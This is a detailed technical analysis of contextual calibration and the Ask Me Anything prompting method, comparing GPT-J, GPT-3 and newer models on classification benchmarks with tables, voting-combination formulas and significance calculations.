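After rescaling, these become 43% and 57%, so the answer flips to Negative.

For a task with two answers, the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold, in this case from 50% to 61.8%. It doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews from most to least positive, so it can help only if the model already distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones to some degree. If a model gives true and false claims the same distribution of probabilities, no threshold will separate them.

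Zhao and colleagues average over three content-free inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. This takes three extra runs of the model per prompt, which adds little computation if all test items share the same demonstrations, but more if the demonstrations change with every item, as they did in most of OpenAI's own SuperGLUE tests. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to look for ways to estimate the bias with less computation.

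### GPT-3 2.7B and 175B with the same correction

The paper covers six classification datasets: SST-2, DBPedia, CB, RTE, AGNews (four news topics) and TREC (six types of question). Each has scores for zero, one, four and eight demonstrations, giving 24 comparisons between the 2.7B and 175B models. The calibrated 2.7B model beats the uncalibrated 175B model in five of them.

| Dataset and number of demonstrations | 2.7B | 2.7B, calibrated | 175B | 175B, calibrated |
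|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 0 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| AGNews, 4 | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| CB, 0 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 48.2 |
| CB, 4 | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| DBPedia, 0 | 36.0 | 38.7 | 22.0 | 59.7 |

The 19.3-point lead comes from AGNews with no demonstrations, where the calibrated 2.7B model scores 63.2 and the uncalibrated 175B model scores 43.9. (The lead on CB is slightly larger, at 19.6 points.) But calibration raises the 175B model's AGNews score to 73.9, 10.7 points above the 2.7B model's. When both models are calibrated, the 2.7B model wins only one of the 24 comparisons, CB with no demonstrations, by one item out of 56.

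Even the five wins are weaker evidence for calibration than they seem. In the three zero-shot cases, the 2.7B model was already ahead before the correction because the 175B model did badly without demonstrations. On CB with four demonstrations, the 175B model's score varied so much between sets of demonstrations that the 2.7B model's nine-point lead is weak evidence.

Averages over the six datasets show how much of the gap the correction closes:

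| Demonstrations | 2.7B | 2.7B, calibrated | 175B | 175B, calibrated | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 62.1 | 2.5 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 46.1 | 60.7 | 67.2 | 76.3 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 13.7 |

With demonstrations in the prompt, calibrating both models improves the small one by about 14 points and the large one by 6 to 9, which shrinks the gap between them by a quarter to a third. Without demonstrations, the large model gains more than the small one and the gap grows. The headline result comes from this second setting, where calibrating both models helps the large one most.

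On average, the calibrated 2.7B model scores 63.6 with eight demonstrations, below the 67.7 that the uncalibrated 175B model scores with one. This comparison is unequal, but it could still be useful to someone who can only run a small model and wants to know whether it reaches the scores people were then getting from the large one. Calibration takes almost no extra work, though, so anyone who can see the large model's probabilities has no reason to leave it out. The choice of baseline matters beyond this paper because Arora and colleagues later used some of these GPT-3 scores as the standard for GPT-J.

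Small models do badly on RTE, which tests whether a claim follows from a text, and a bias towards one answer doesn't seem to be the main reason. Zhao and colleagues used the same "True or False?" wording as OpenAI. If the 2.7B model failed mainly because it favours one of those two words, calibration should help a lot, yet its calibrated accuracy is only 49.5% to 54.8%. Either the model can't do the task or the prompt doesn't elicit the ability, and the calibration results don't show which. On LAMA with eight demonstrations, the calibrated 2.7B model reaches 42.5% and the calibrated 175B model about 64%, as one would expect if the small model doesn't know the missing facts.

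### Calibration on GPT-J

*Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (Abbas, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the same correction to GPT-J on seven classification datasets, five of which Zhao and colleagues had also used. It compared the correction with its own method, linear probe calibration. The table gives average accuracy.

| Demonstrations | GPT-J | Contextual calibration | Linear probe calibration |
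|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| 1 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 62.8 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 76.4 |

Contextual calibration adds 10.9 points with one demonstration but only 1.7 with eight, so a user who has eight labelled examples gets most of the benefit by putting them all in the prompt. The correction also lowers accuracy in 7 of the 28 combinations of dataset and number of demonstrations. The published code from Abbas and colleagues tests SST-2 on a sample of 300 items, and the zero-shot scores on every other dataset except RTE are consistent with samples of that size. A single score from 300 items has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so some of the drops are small enough to be noise. The drop from 66.3% to 58.0% on SST-2 with no demonstrations is harder to dismiss as noise.

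Linear probe calibration does better because it learns the correction from labelled examples. It multiplies the answer probabilities by a small matrix and adds an offset, using gradient descent to fit both to the labels. The paper stresses that five examples can be enough, but the GPT-J runs used 30 to 300. With that many, the method is closer to PET than to prompting, because it needs about as many labels as PET or more, although the model's own parameters stay fixed.

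A rival method, prototypical calibration, clusters the model's outputs on 500 to 3,000 further examples and assigns an answer to each cluster. It averages 59.6 on GPT-J with no demonstrations and 75.3 with eight. When Abbas and colleagues gave it only as many examples as their own method used, those averages fell to 49.3 and 69.4, both slightly below contextual calibration's. So the better corrections seem to get much of their advantage from extra data.

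### Answers longer than one token

The original method works best when each answer is a single token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested it on eight datasets with longer answers, such as "card delivery estimate" for a question to a bank. GPT-J's average F1 fell from 38.7 to 12.9. Long answers have tiny probabilities for an input like "N/A", and dividing by these probabilities inflates the answers' scores so much that the model chooses them almost regardless of the actual input.

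Their remedy is to score answers per token, as OpenAI mostly did, before dividing. This raises GPT-J to 49.9. They also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1:

| Average F1 | 8B | 8B, calibrated | 70B | 70B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (8 datasets) | 54.2 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions (3 datasets) | 43.9 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 58.8 |

The calibrated 8B model beats the uncalibrated 70B model on both classification and multiple-choice questions. When both models are calibrated, the 8B model is only one point behind on average on classification, and it is ahead on five of the eight datasets, mostly by narrow margins. This is a much better result for a small model than the one from GPT-3, but the two Llama models were only 2.3 points apart before calibration. The conditions were also unusual, because some of the datasets have 50 to 150 categories and the prompt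 contained only five demonstrations and no list of categories. For much of the test, the prompt therefore didn't include the correct label. On AG News and SST-5, where five demonstrations can cover every category, calibration made both models worse. On the multiple-choice questions, it raised both models' scores by about eight points and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

### Biases in recent small models

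The order of demonstrations still matters, though probably less than it did for GPT-3 2.7B. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, on classification, exam questions and mathematics. Reordering the same demonstrations produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. Replacing them had only about 14% more effect on average. These figures aren't directly comparable with the swing from 54.3% to 93.4%, because that is the gap between the worst and best orders rather than a standard deviation, and it comes from four demonstrations rather than at least eight.

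Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found much more severe biases. They gave models eight demonstrations, evenly split between two answers, and tried 20 pairs of answer words. Llama 3 8B gave the same answer to at least 80% of the test items for 13 of the 18 pairs they could evaluate, and the 2026 model Qwen3.5 9B did so for 7 of 20. Some of this bias is probably due to the setup. Llama 3 scored about 50% on their film reviews, whereas Abbas and colleagues measured 91.8% for the much older GPT-J on SST-2, also with eight demonstrations. Guo and Yuan also report that a space after "Answer:" can change the direction of the bias.

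Their results also cast doubt on Zhao and colleagues' explanations. Majority-label bias can't arise when the demonstrations are evenly split. When the two answers alternated and the order did matter, models tended not to repeat the last answer in the prompt. When one word in a pair was much more common than the other, models favored it in only 7 of 14 cases.

Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance of answers in 10 of the 19 worst cases for Llama 3 and Qwen3.5. Batch calibration, a later method that estimates the bias from the model's average output on the test items, did so in all 19 and in every case from three other models. But accuracy didn't recover in a fifth of all these cases. Batch calibration also needs a set of test items whose correct answers are roughly balanced. If most of the claims in a batch are true, the method will treat the model's correct preference for "True"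 as a bias.

How much calibration helps today depends heavily on whether the model is instruction-tuned. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured the bias of 12 open models and found that it was usually smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 91% of the yes/no questions in one reading-comprehension set. Across six datasets of yes/no and inference questions, contextual calibration raised the base version's accuracy by 9.6 points on average, but the instruction-tuned version's by only 2.0.

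The correction can also do harm. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, it lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, depending on the subject, and made its choice of letters far more lopsided. Evidently the model's preference among the letters when "N/A" replaced the question was a poor predictor of its preference on real questions. Batch calibration changed the same scores by less than a point. Bhatt and Ivanova's own method, which estimates the bias from 100 questions with known answers, was also harmless on MMLU, but its corrections rarely worked for a different prompt, model or dataset, so a user has to estimate the bias again whenever one of these changes.

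## Ask Me Anything: how GPT-J's prompts are built and its answers combined

The calibration results don't show whether small models can't do RTE or only struggle with the "True or False?" prompt. Arora and colleagues (ICLR 2023) tried other prompts on GPT-J without changing its parameters. In their method, Ask Me Anything (AMA), GPT-J turns each claim into an ordinary question and then answers it. It does this several times with different prompts, and a statistical procedure combines the answers into one label without access to the correct answers.

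The aim was to avoid searching for one perfect prompt. Lead author Simran Arora said in a Snorkel AI interview, *Ask Me Anything approach bolsters foundation models* (2023), that smaller models are even more sensitive than large ones to small changes in a prompt.

### Restrictive, cloze and open-ended prompts

The paper's running example is the claim "John went to the park". In the accompanying text, John invited Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* at the theater, so the correct answer is "False", although the film's title could mislead a model. The restrictive prompt ends in "True or False?", while an open-ended question prompt contains a question such as "Where did John invite Mark?" A third format, the cloze prompt, leaves a gap at the end of a sentence for the model to fill.

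Arora and colleagues wrote three SuperGLUE tasks in each format and ran them all on GPT-J:

| Format | CB | WSC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, 8 demonstrations | 22.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Restrictive, calibrated | 58.9 | – | 59.2 | – |
| Cloze | 48.2 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Open-ended question | 83.3 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

Open-ended questions raise the average by 30 points, but two thirds of that gain comes from CB, which has 56 items. The starting score on CB is also unusually low; in another of the paper's experiments, five prompts in GPT-3's restrictive format averaged about 37%.

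A large part of the gain on CB seems to come from removing a bias. Under a restrictive prompt with two demonstrations per answer, GPT-J's F1 was 55.6 for "True", 0.0 for "False" and 12.5 for "Neither". These scores are consistent with the model answering "Neither" on 43 of the 56 items and never answering "False", which was correct for half of the items. Calibration can correct this sort of bias without rewording the prompt, and it achieves about 60% of the open-ended question's gain on CB. On RTE it comes within three points of the open-ended question, a difference that could easily be chance on 277 items. The rewording clearly does more than calibration on CB, where it scores 24 points higher.

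The gain on WSC is smaller than it looks. The correct answer is "No" for 66 of the 104 items, so always answering "No" scores 63.5%, and the open-ended question beats that by only six items. With the sentence "Mark went to the park with his dog," GPT-J has to judge whether "his" refers to Mark under the restrictive prompt, and say what "his" refers to under the open-ended one. Accuracy rises to 74.7% with a more precise question, where GPT-J first picks out the phrase "his dog" and then answers "Whose dog?"

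Arora and colleagues also point out that scaling GPT-3 from 6.7B to 175B parameters brought much larger relative gains on tasks with restrictive prompts than on tasks with open-ended ones. Because that comparison involves different tasks, the GPT-J test, which changes only the prompts, is better evidence of the prompts' effect. It suggests that small models' poor scores on CB are due in large part to the prompt. On RTE, however, no single format gets GPT-J much above 60%.

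### Question patterns in the training text

Arora and colleagues suggest that GPT-J does better with questions because its training text, the Pile, contains so many of them. In a random 2% of the Pile, they found 222 uses of phrases such as "true or false?" and "yes or no?", about 378,000 questions with words like "Is" or "Did", and about 640,000 questions with words like "Who" or "Where".

This is only a correlation, and the counts exaggerate it, because the search for questions matches nearly any question while the search for restrictive patterns matches only a few exact phrases. A yes/no question followed directly by "yes" or "no" is closer to AMA's prompts. The sample has about 8,200 of those, still 37 times the number of restrictive patterns. Showing that the training text causes the difference would require training models on texts with different shares of questions, which Arora and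 colleagues didn't do.

Ask Me Anything also suggests that common-token bias plays a part, but its own results fit this explanation poorly. In the sample, "no" is 36 times as common as "yes", yet the zero-shot scores on WSC are exactly those of a model that always answers "Yes". "Neither" is rarer than "true" and "false", but it seems to have been the answer GPT-J gave most often on CB.

### From a claim to a vote

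Rewriting thousands of test items as questions by hand would take too long, so AMA has GPT-J do it. Each prompt-chain contains a question prompt and an answer prompt. For the claim about John, a question prompt in AMA's style looks like this (with fewer demonstrations than the real ones):

```
Rewrite the statement as a question.

Statement: Anna sold her bicycle
Question: Did Anna sell her bicycle?

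Statement: John went to the park
Question:
```

GPT-J should continue with "Did John go to the park?" A program then copies that question into the answer prompt, together with the text about John:

```
Answer the question from the context.

Context: The museum closes at six.
Question: Can visitors enter the museum at midnight?
Answer: No, it closes at six

Context: John invited Mark to watch Jurassic Park at the theater.
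Question: Did John go to the park?
Answer:
```

If GPT-J writes "No", the chain votes "False". Another chain might ask "Where did John go?" and get the answer "theater". That doesn't match the park in the claim, so this chain would also vote "False".

AMA uses three to six chains per task, with three on CB and WSC, for example, and five on RTE. Arora and colleagues vary the chains by changing the demonstrations or the style of question, which can be yes/no, "who" or "where", multiple-choice or cloze. They can also pair the same question prompt with different answer prompts. Each chain stays the same for every item in a task.

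The paper's appendix shows a good deal of tailoring to individual tasks, although the paper describes these prompts as task-agnostic. The WSC chain has an extra step that extracts the phrase containing the pronoun. On WiC, GPT-J lists synonyms for the word in its sentence. On Natural Questions, it first generates text about the topic and then answers from that text. Someone has to design each of these prompts and write the demonstrations, so AMA reduces prompt engineering but doesn't eliminate it.

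Some chains don't use an open-ended question either. For SST-2, the film-review task, the AMA prompt in the appendix has the same instruction as the ordinary few-shot prompt, which is to label each text as positive or negative. The visible difference is in the demonstrations, with two negative reviews and one positive in the few-shot prompt and two of each in the AMA prompt. Yet GPT-J scores 64.9% with few-shot prompting and 94.5% with an average AMA chain. Zhao and colleagues had already found that the choice and order of demonstrations can cause swings of this size on SST-2, so the demonstrations are a likelier explanation than the question format.

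Open-ended answers cause a problem when the task has a fixed list of categories. When asked what a DBPedia text about a periodical describes, GPT-J tends to answer "journal", which is right but isn't one of the 14 categories. AMA therefore adds a step that gives GPT-J the list and asks it to pick the category that fits "journal", in this case "written work". Arora and colleagues report that prompting with this step beats few-shot prompting by 33.3% on DBPedia and 11.1% on AGNews. The step is itself a restrictive prompt, but an easier one because GPT-J has already summarised the text in a word or two. GPT-J can still get it wrong, as when it summarised one text as being about an automobile and then gave "automobile" as the category instead of "mean of transportation".

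The question step can also fail, especially on sentences that are long, complicated or negated. One demonstration in the RTE prompt turns "the test was not hard" into "Was the test hard?" Answering "No" to that question supports the claim, so a program that always treats "No" as "False" would record the wrong vote.

### Why a majority vote can fail

Arora and colleagues took a majority vote on each item across five restrictive prompts in GPT-3's format. The vote scored 39.3% on CB, about two points above the average prompt, and 54.5% on RTE, two points below the average.

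A majority vote gives every prompt the same weight, although some are better than others. Even when only the demonstrations changed, the best and worst of five prompts were 12.1 points apart on average over CB, RTE and WSC.

The prompts also tend to fail on the same items. Arora and colleagues found that when at least one of two prompts got an item wrong, both did 40% to 42% of the time. For two prompts that are each right 60% of the time and err independently, this share would be 25% (0.16/0.64).

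A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how much this matters. Suppose N voters each have accuracy p, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of voters who are right on an item then has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The factor in brackets is the penalty for shared errors, so N prompts are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If prompts with 60% accuracy share 42% of their errors, ρ is about 0.32, and five prompts are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more prompts cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about three.

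Current models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

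### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Weak supervision tries to give more accurate voters more weight without using labeled examples. Smith, Fries and colleagues had already applied it to prompts in *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), where they used the combined votes to train a separate classifier. AMA uses the combined vote directly as the answer.

It may seem impossible to grade voters without an answer key, but three independent voters are enough. Suppose three chains vote on many two-answer items, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 that the user doesn't know. Write each vote v and the correct answer y as +1 for "True" and −1 for "False", and let a voter's score be a = 2 × accuracy − 1. If the voters err independently, the average product of two votes equals the product of their scores:

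$$\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = a_i a_j.$$

The left side needs no labels, because it's just twice the agreement rate minus 1. Here the 0.9 voter agrees with each of the others on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the two weaker voters agree with each other on 52%. So

$$a_1a_2 = 0.16, \qquad a_1a_3 = 0.16, \qquad a_2a_3 = 0.04.$$

These are the equations of the triplet method in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020). Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one voter:

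$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8, \qquad a_2 = a_3 = \frac{0.16}{0.8} = 0.2.$$

Converting back gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Reversing all three signs would also solve the equations, so the user has to assume the voters are generally better than chance.

The best weight for an independent voter is the logarithm of its odds of being right, if both answers are equally common. That gives ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the strong voter and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for each weak one. Suppose the strong chain votes "False" on the claim about John, and the word "Park" misleads the other two into voting "True". A majority vote returns "True". The weighted vote has 2.20 for "False" against 0.81 for "True", so it returns "False", which has an 80% probability of being correct. The two weak voters together cannot outvote the strong one in this example, so the weighted vote is right 90% of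 the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

Shared errors can ruin the calculation. Suppose the two weak chains always vote the same way. Their average product is then 1 instead of 0.04, and the same equations give the strong voter an accuracy of 0.58 and each weak chain an accuracy of 1. The method treats the weak chains' agreement as proof of accuracy, so it relies entirely on them. A user therefore has to find out which voters depend on one another before estimating their accuracies.

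### How AMA combines the votes

AMA begins with this search for dependencies. It represents the chains and the unknown correct label as points in a graph. An edge joins two chains if their votes are still related once the correct label and the other chains' votes are known. (The paper's main text states this the wrong way round, but its appendix has it right.)

AMA finds the edges by inverting the covariance matrix of the votes, which records how they vary together. If the matrix included the correct label, a zero in the inverse would mean that two chains have no edge between them. Because the label is missing, its influence makes all the chains look related. This influence forms a simple, regular pattern across the whole inverse, while direct links between chains appear as a few isolated large entries. Robust principal component analysis, a standard technique, separates the two. AMA then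 keeps only the largest isolated entry as an edge, or no edge if the matrix looks too noisy.

With the graph in hand, AMA estimates the accuracies from equations similar to those above, and then picks the most probable label. For two answers, the appendix gives the model as

$$\Pr(y, v) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_i v_i y + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \theta_{ij} v_i v_j\Bigr),$$

where E is the set of edges between chains and θ measures the strength of each link. Without edges, θᵢ is half a voter's log odds, which gives the weighted vote from the example. The second sum doesn't contain y, so it cancels out when one compares "True" with "False" for a given set of votes. An edge therefore affects the final label only by changing the weights θᵢ.

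On ReCoRD and the four question-answering tasks, AMA takes a majority vote instead of using weak supervision, because the possible answers are too varied for the weak-supervision model.

### What each part contributes

To separate the effect of reformatting prompts from that of combining answers, Arora and colleagues combined the answers from ordinary few-shot prompts, with three demonstrations each and no reformatting, and compared the result with full AMA. The table shows those scores alongside their results for AMA's chains. It omits COPA because chains can abstain on that task, which makes a single chain's average misleadingly low.

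| Task | Few-shot, average prompt | Few-shot, weak supervision | AMA, average chain | AMA, majority vote | AMA, weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 23.8 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 53.5 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| WSC | 46.2 | 38.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 |
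| AGNews | 70.3 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| Amazon (product categories) | 61.9 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Average | 44.7 | 47.6 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 63.6 |

Full AMA scores 19 points higher than an average few-shot prompt, and most of that gain comes from the new prompts. Switching to an average AMA chain adds 15 points, taking a majority vote over the chains adds two, and weak supervision adds two more. The 15 points aren't all due to asking open-ended questions, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, including their demonstrations and the extra steps.

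Combining votes does little for bad prompts. Without reformatting, weak supervision raises the average score by three points. The entire gain comes from CB, where the score rises to 50.0, which is what a model would get by answering "False" every time.

Arora and colleagues report that weak supervision does at least as well as a majority vote on 16 of 20 tasks, but those 16 include five where AMA itself uses a majority vote. On the other 15 of the 20 tasks, weak supervision is better on six, equal on five and slightly worse on four. The average gain across these 15 is one point, and the gain on CB is a single item.

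RTE is the exception, where weak supervision raises the score from 66.0 to 75.1, more than either of the other parts does. The gain depends on the one edge in the graph, since AMA scores 65.1 if it assumes that the chains are independent. The 75.1 is surprisingly high for these chains. Five fully independent chains with 61.4% accuracy would reach only about 71% by majority vote, and a vote weighted using 1,000 labelled examples reached 71.4%. Five yes/no votes allow only 32 voting patterns, so a small change in the weights can flip the label for many items at once. The result may well be real, but it comes from one task with 277 items, so it would be risky to expect the same elsewhere.

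Gains on other tasks were small partly because knowing the voters' accuracies helps little when those accuracies are similar. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the vote weighted with labelled examples did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same with nine recent models on MNLI, an inference dataset PET also used. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and weighting by accuracy raised this by 0.2 points. Using error rates estimated without labels lowered it to 70.7%, probably because the judges' errors were strongly correlated.

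Other recent results are more favourable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that label-free methods using the correlations between models' answers consistently beat majority voting. In one case reported in *CARE* (2026), the combined preferences of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters beat a single 72B judge on ten benchmarks, though that comparison doesn't show how a panel of large judges would do. The best method seems to depend on how the errors overlap, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends choosing among voting rules with a small set of trusted labels, a check that AMA lacks.

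### Learning from the unlabelled test items

AMA's combiner needs many items to estimate how often the chains agree. Arora and colleagues fit it on the test items plus 1,000 items from the training set, all without labels, so the correct answers don't leak into the method. But fitting still uses the whole test set before AMA labels any of it.

Removing the additional training items lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on RTE and didn't lower it on WSC or AGNews. This is better than one might expect from so little data. In the example with three voters, the two weak ones have an average product of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.06 for 277 items, so the estimate could easily be zero or below. But the combiner could still learn from the test items in all of these runs, so the results don't show how well its weights would work on new items.

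This hardly matters to someone with thousands of documents to label, because the whole batch is available from the start. Someone who asks one question at a time would need to collect similar questions first or use a majority vote instead, which is almost as good on most of these tasks.

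## Ask Me Anything: GPT-J against GPT-3 on 20 benchmarks

With AMA, GPT-J scored higher than few-shot GPT-3 on 15 of the 20 benchmarks that Arora and colleagues tested. The table below is ordered from GPT-J's largest lead to its largest deficit. On Amazon, the model sorts products into nine categories, and on StoryCloze it picks the better of two endings to a four-sentence story. WebQuestions consists of simple factual questions with no passage to consult. RealTimeQA consists of questions about recent news, with several news articles included in the prompt.

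| Benchmark | Test items | GPT-J, 3 demonstrations | GPT-J, AMA | GPT-3 175B, few-shot | k for GPT-3 | AMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9,000 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 | 8 | +26.3 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 32.3 | 51.6 | 36.5 | 20 | +15.1 |
| AGNews | 7,600 | 74.5 | 86.4 | 79.1 | 8 | +7.3 |
| WiC | 638 | 53.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 32 | +5.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 1,000 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 50 | +3.9 |
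| WSC | 104 | 36.5 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 32 | +2.9 |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 29.1 | 44.1 | 41.5 | 64 | +2.6 |
| CB | 56 | 25.0 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 32 | +1.8 |
| RTE | 277 | 58.8 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 32 | +1.8 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 50 | +1.0 |
| DBPedia | 70,000 | 50.7 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 8 | +0.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 33.8 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 50 | +0.7 |
| RealTimeQA | 187 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
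| SST-2 | 1,821 | 64.9 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 8 | +0.1 |
| StoryCloze | 1,871 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 70 | +0.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 32 | −8.0 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 32 | −10.3 |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 64 | −10.3 |
| MultiRC | 953 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 32 | −11.0 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 89.0 | 32 | −14.6 |
| Average | | 48.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 | | +0.8 |

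The scores are F1 on DROP, MultiRC and RealTimeQA, and accuracy elsewhere.

Most of GPT-J's wins are narrow, while its losses are large. Eight of the 15 wins are by less than two points, and five of those are by less than one. The smallest loss is eight points.

GPT-J's lead in average score depends on one benchmark, Amazon. Without it, GPT-3 leads by 64.1 to 63.6. On the eight SuperGLUE tasks, each model wins four, but GPT-3's average is about four points higher. On the other 12 benchmarks, GPT-J loses only on Natural Questions.

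Even so, AMA greatly improves GPT-J's results. With three ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J beats GPT-3 only on Amazon, so the other 14 wins depend on the new prompts and the combined votes.

### Leads too small to measure

On CB, GPT-J got 47 of 56 items right and GPT-3 got 46. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.839 \times 0.161}{56} + \frac{0.821 \times 0.179}{56}} \approx 0.071,$$

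or 7.1 points, four times the size of the lead. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. On CB that would take a lead of about 14 points, or eight items.

The same calculation leaves 12 of the 20 comparisons undecided:

| Benchmark | AMA's lead | Lead in items | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | +3.9 | 39 | 2.1 |
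| WSC | +2.9 | 3 | 5.9 |
| WebQuestions | +2.6 | 53 | 1.6 |
| CB | +1.8 | 1 | 7.1 |
| RTE | +1.8 | 5 | 3.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 | +1.0 | 10 | 2.2 |
| DBPedia | +0.7 | – | 3.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | +0.7 | 8 | 2.0 |
| RealTimeQA | +0.6 | about 1 | 5.0 |
| SST-2 | +0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| StoryCloze | +0.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| COPA | −8.0 | −8 | 4.6 |

On DBPedia, a lead of 0.7 points is well within the uncertainty in GPT-3's score, which depends heavily on which demonstrations are in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues tried five random sets of eight demonstrations, accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the average over five sets has a standard error of about 3.5 points. DBPedia's 70,000 test items don't reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of demonstrations. The SST-2 figure includes the same kind of variation, but it is much smaller there.

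That leaves four clear wins for GPT-J (Amazon, DROP, AGNews and WiC) and four clear losses (BoolQ, Natural Questions, MultiRC and ReCoRD). WiC only just passes the threshold, and chance alone would put about one of the 20 comparisons past it.

This count is somewhat too strict, because the two models' errors are probably not independent. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which makes the difference between their scores more reliable. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, GPT-J would also have clear wins on ANLI round 2 and, barely, WebQuestions, and GPT-3 would have one on COPA. The leads on CB, RTE and WSC would still be well within the range of chance. (For RTE, the paper gives 74.7 in its main results and 75.1 in a later table, which would make the lead six items instead of five.)

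The paper reports a margin beside each AMA score, which is the spread over five random seeds. For CB the margin is ±0.0, but this leaves out the much larger uncertainty from having only 56 items.

GPT-J's many small wins are weaker evidence than a simple coin-toss calculation suggests. If the two models were equally good and each benchmark were an independent fair coin toss, GPT-J would win 15 or more out of 20 only 2% of the time. But the benchmarks aren't independent. Three of them are rounds of ANLI, and CB and RTE test the same skill as ANLI. More importantly, a run of tiny wins is what one would expect if someone had put a little more work into one model's prompts than into the other's.

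GPT-J may also have done better on CB than its tie with GPT-3 on accuracy suggests. GPT-3's F1 was only 57.2, while GPT-J with a single AMA chain scored 95.7 for "True", 92.3 for "False" and 28.6 for "Neither", an average of 72.2. However, more than nine points of that 15-point lead may come from a single item. "Neither" seems to be correct for only about five items, and an F1 of 28.6 is consistent with GPT-J getting one of them right.

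### Where the GPT-3 scores came from

Arora and colleagues took GPT-3's classification scores from Zhao and colleagues and nearly all its other scores from the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 therefore had one prompt format per task and no calibration, while GPT-J had three to six prompt-chains designed for each task.

On DBPedia, GPT-J with AMA scores 83.9, which beats GPT-3 only in the uncalibrated run with eight demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 84.6 with four demonstrations and no calibration. Zhao and colleagues also report that GPT-3 scored 86.9 with contextual calibration, using either four or eight demonstrations.

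Calibration also removes most of GPT-J's lead on AGNews. GPT-3 rises from 79.1 to 84.3 with eight demonstrations, and it reaches 85.9 with four, half a point below GPT-J. On SST-2, calibration lowers GPT-3's score slightly, from 95.6 to 95.3. GPT-3 has no calibrated scores with 32 demonstrations on CB or RTE, so whether GPT-J would still win on those two is unknown.

GPT-3's DBPedia score in the comparison also differs from its source. Zhao and colleagues list 82.3 for uncalibrated GPT-3 with eight demonstrations, but Arora and colleagues give 83.2. Someone may have swapped two digits. If this is a mistake, it slightly favors GPT-3 over GPT-J.

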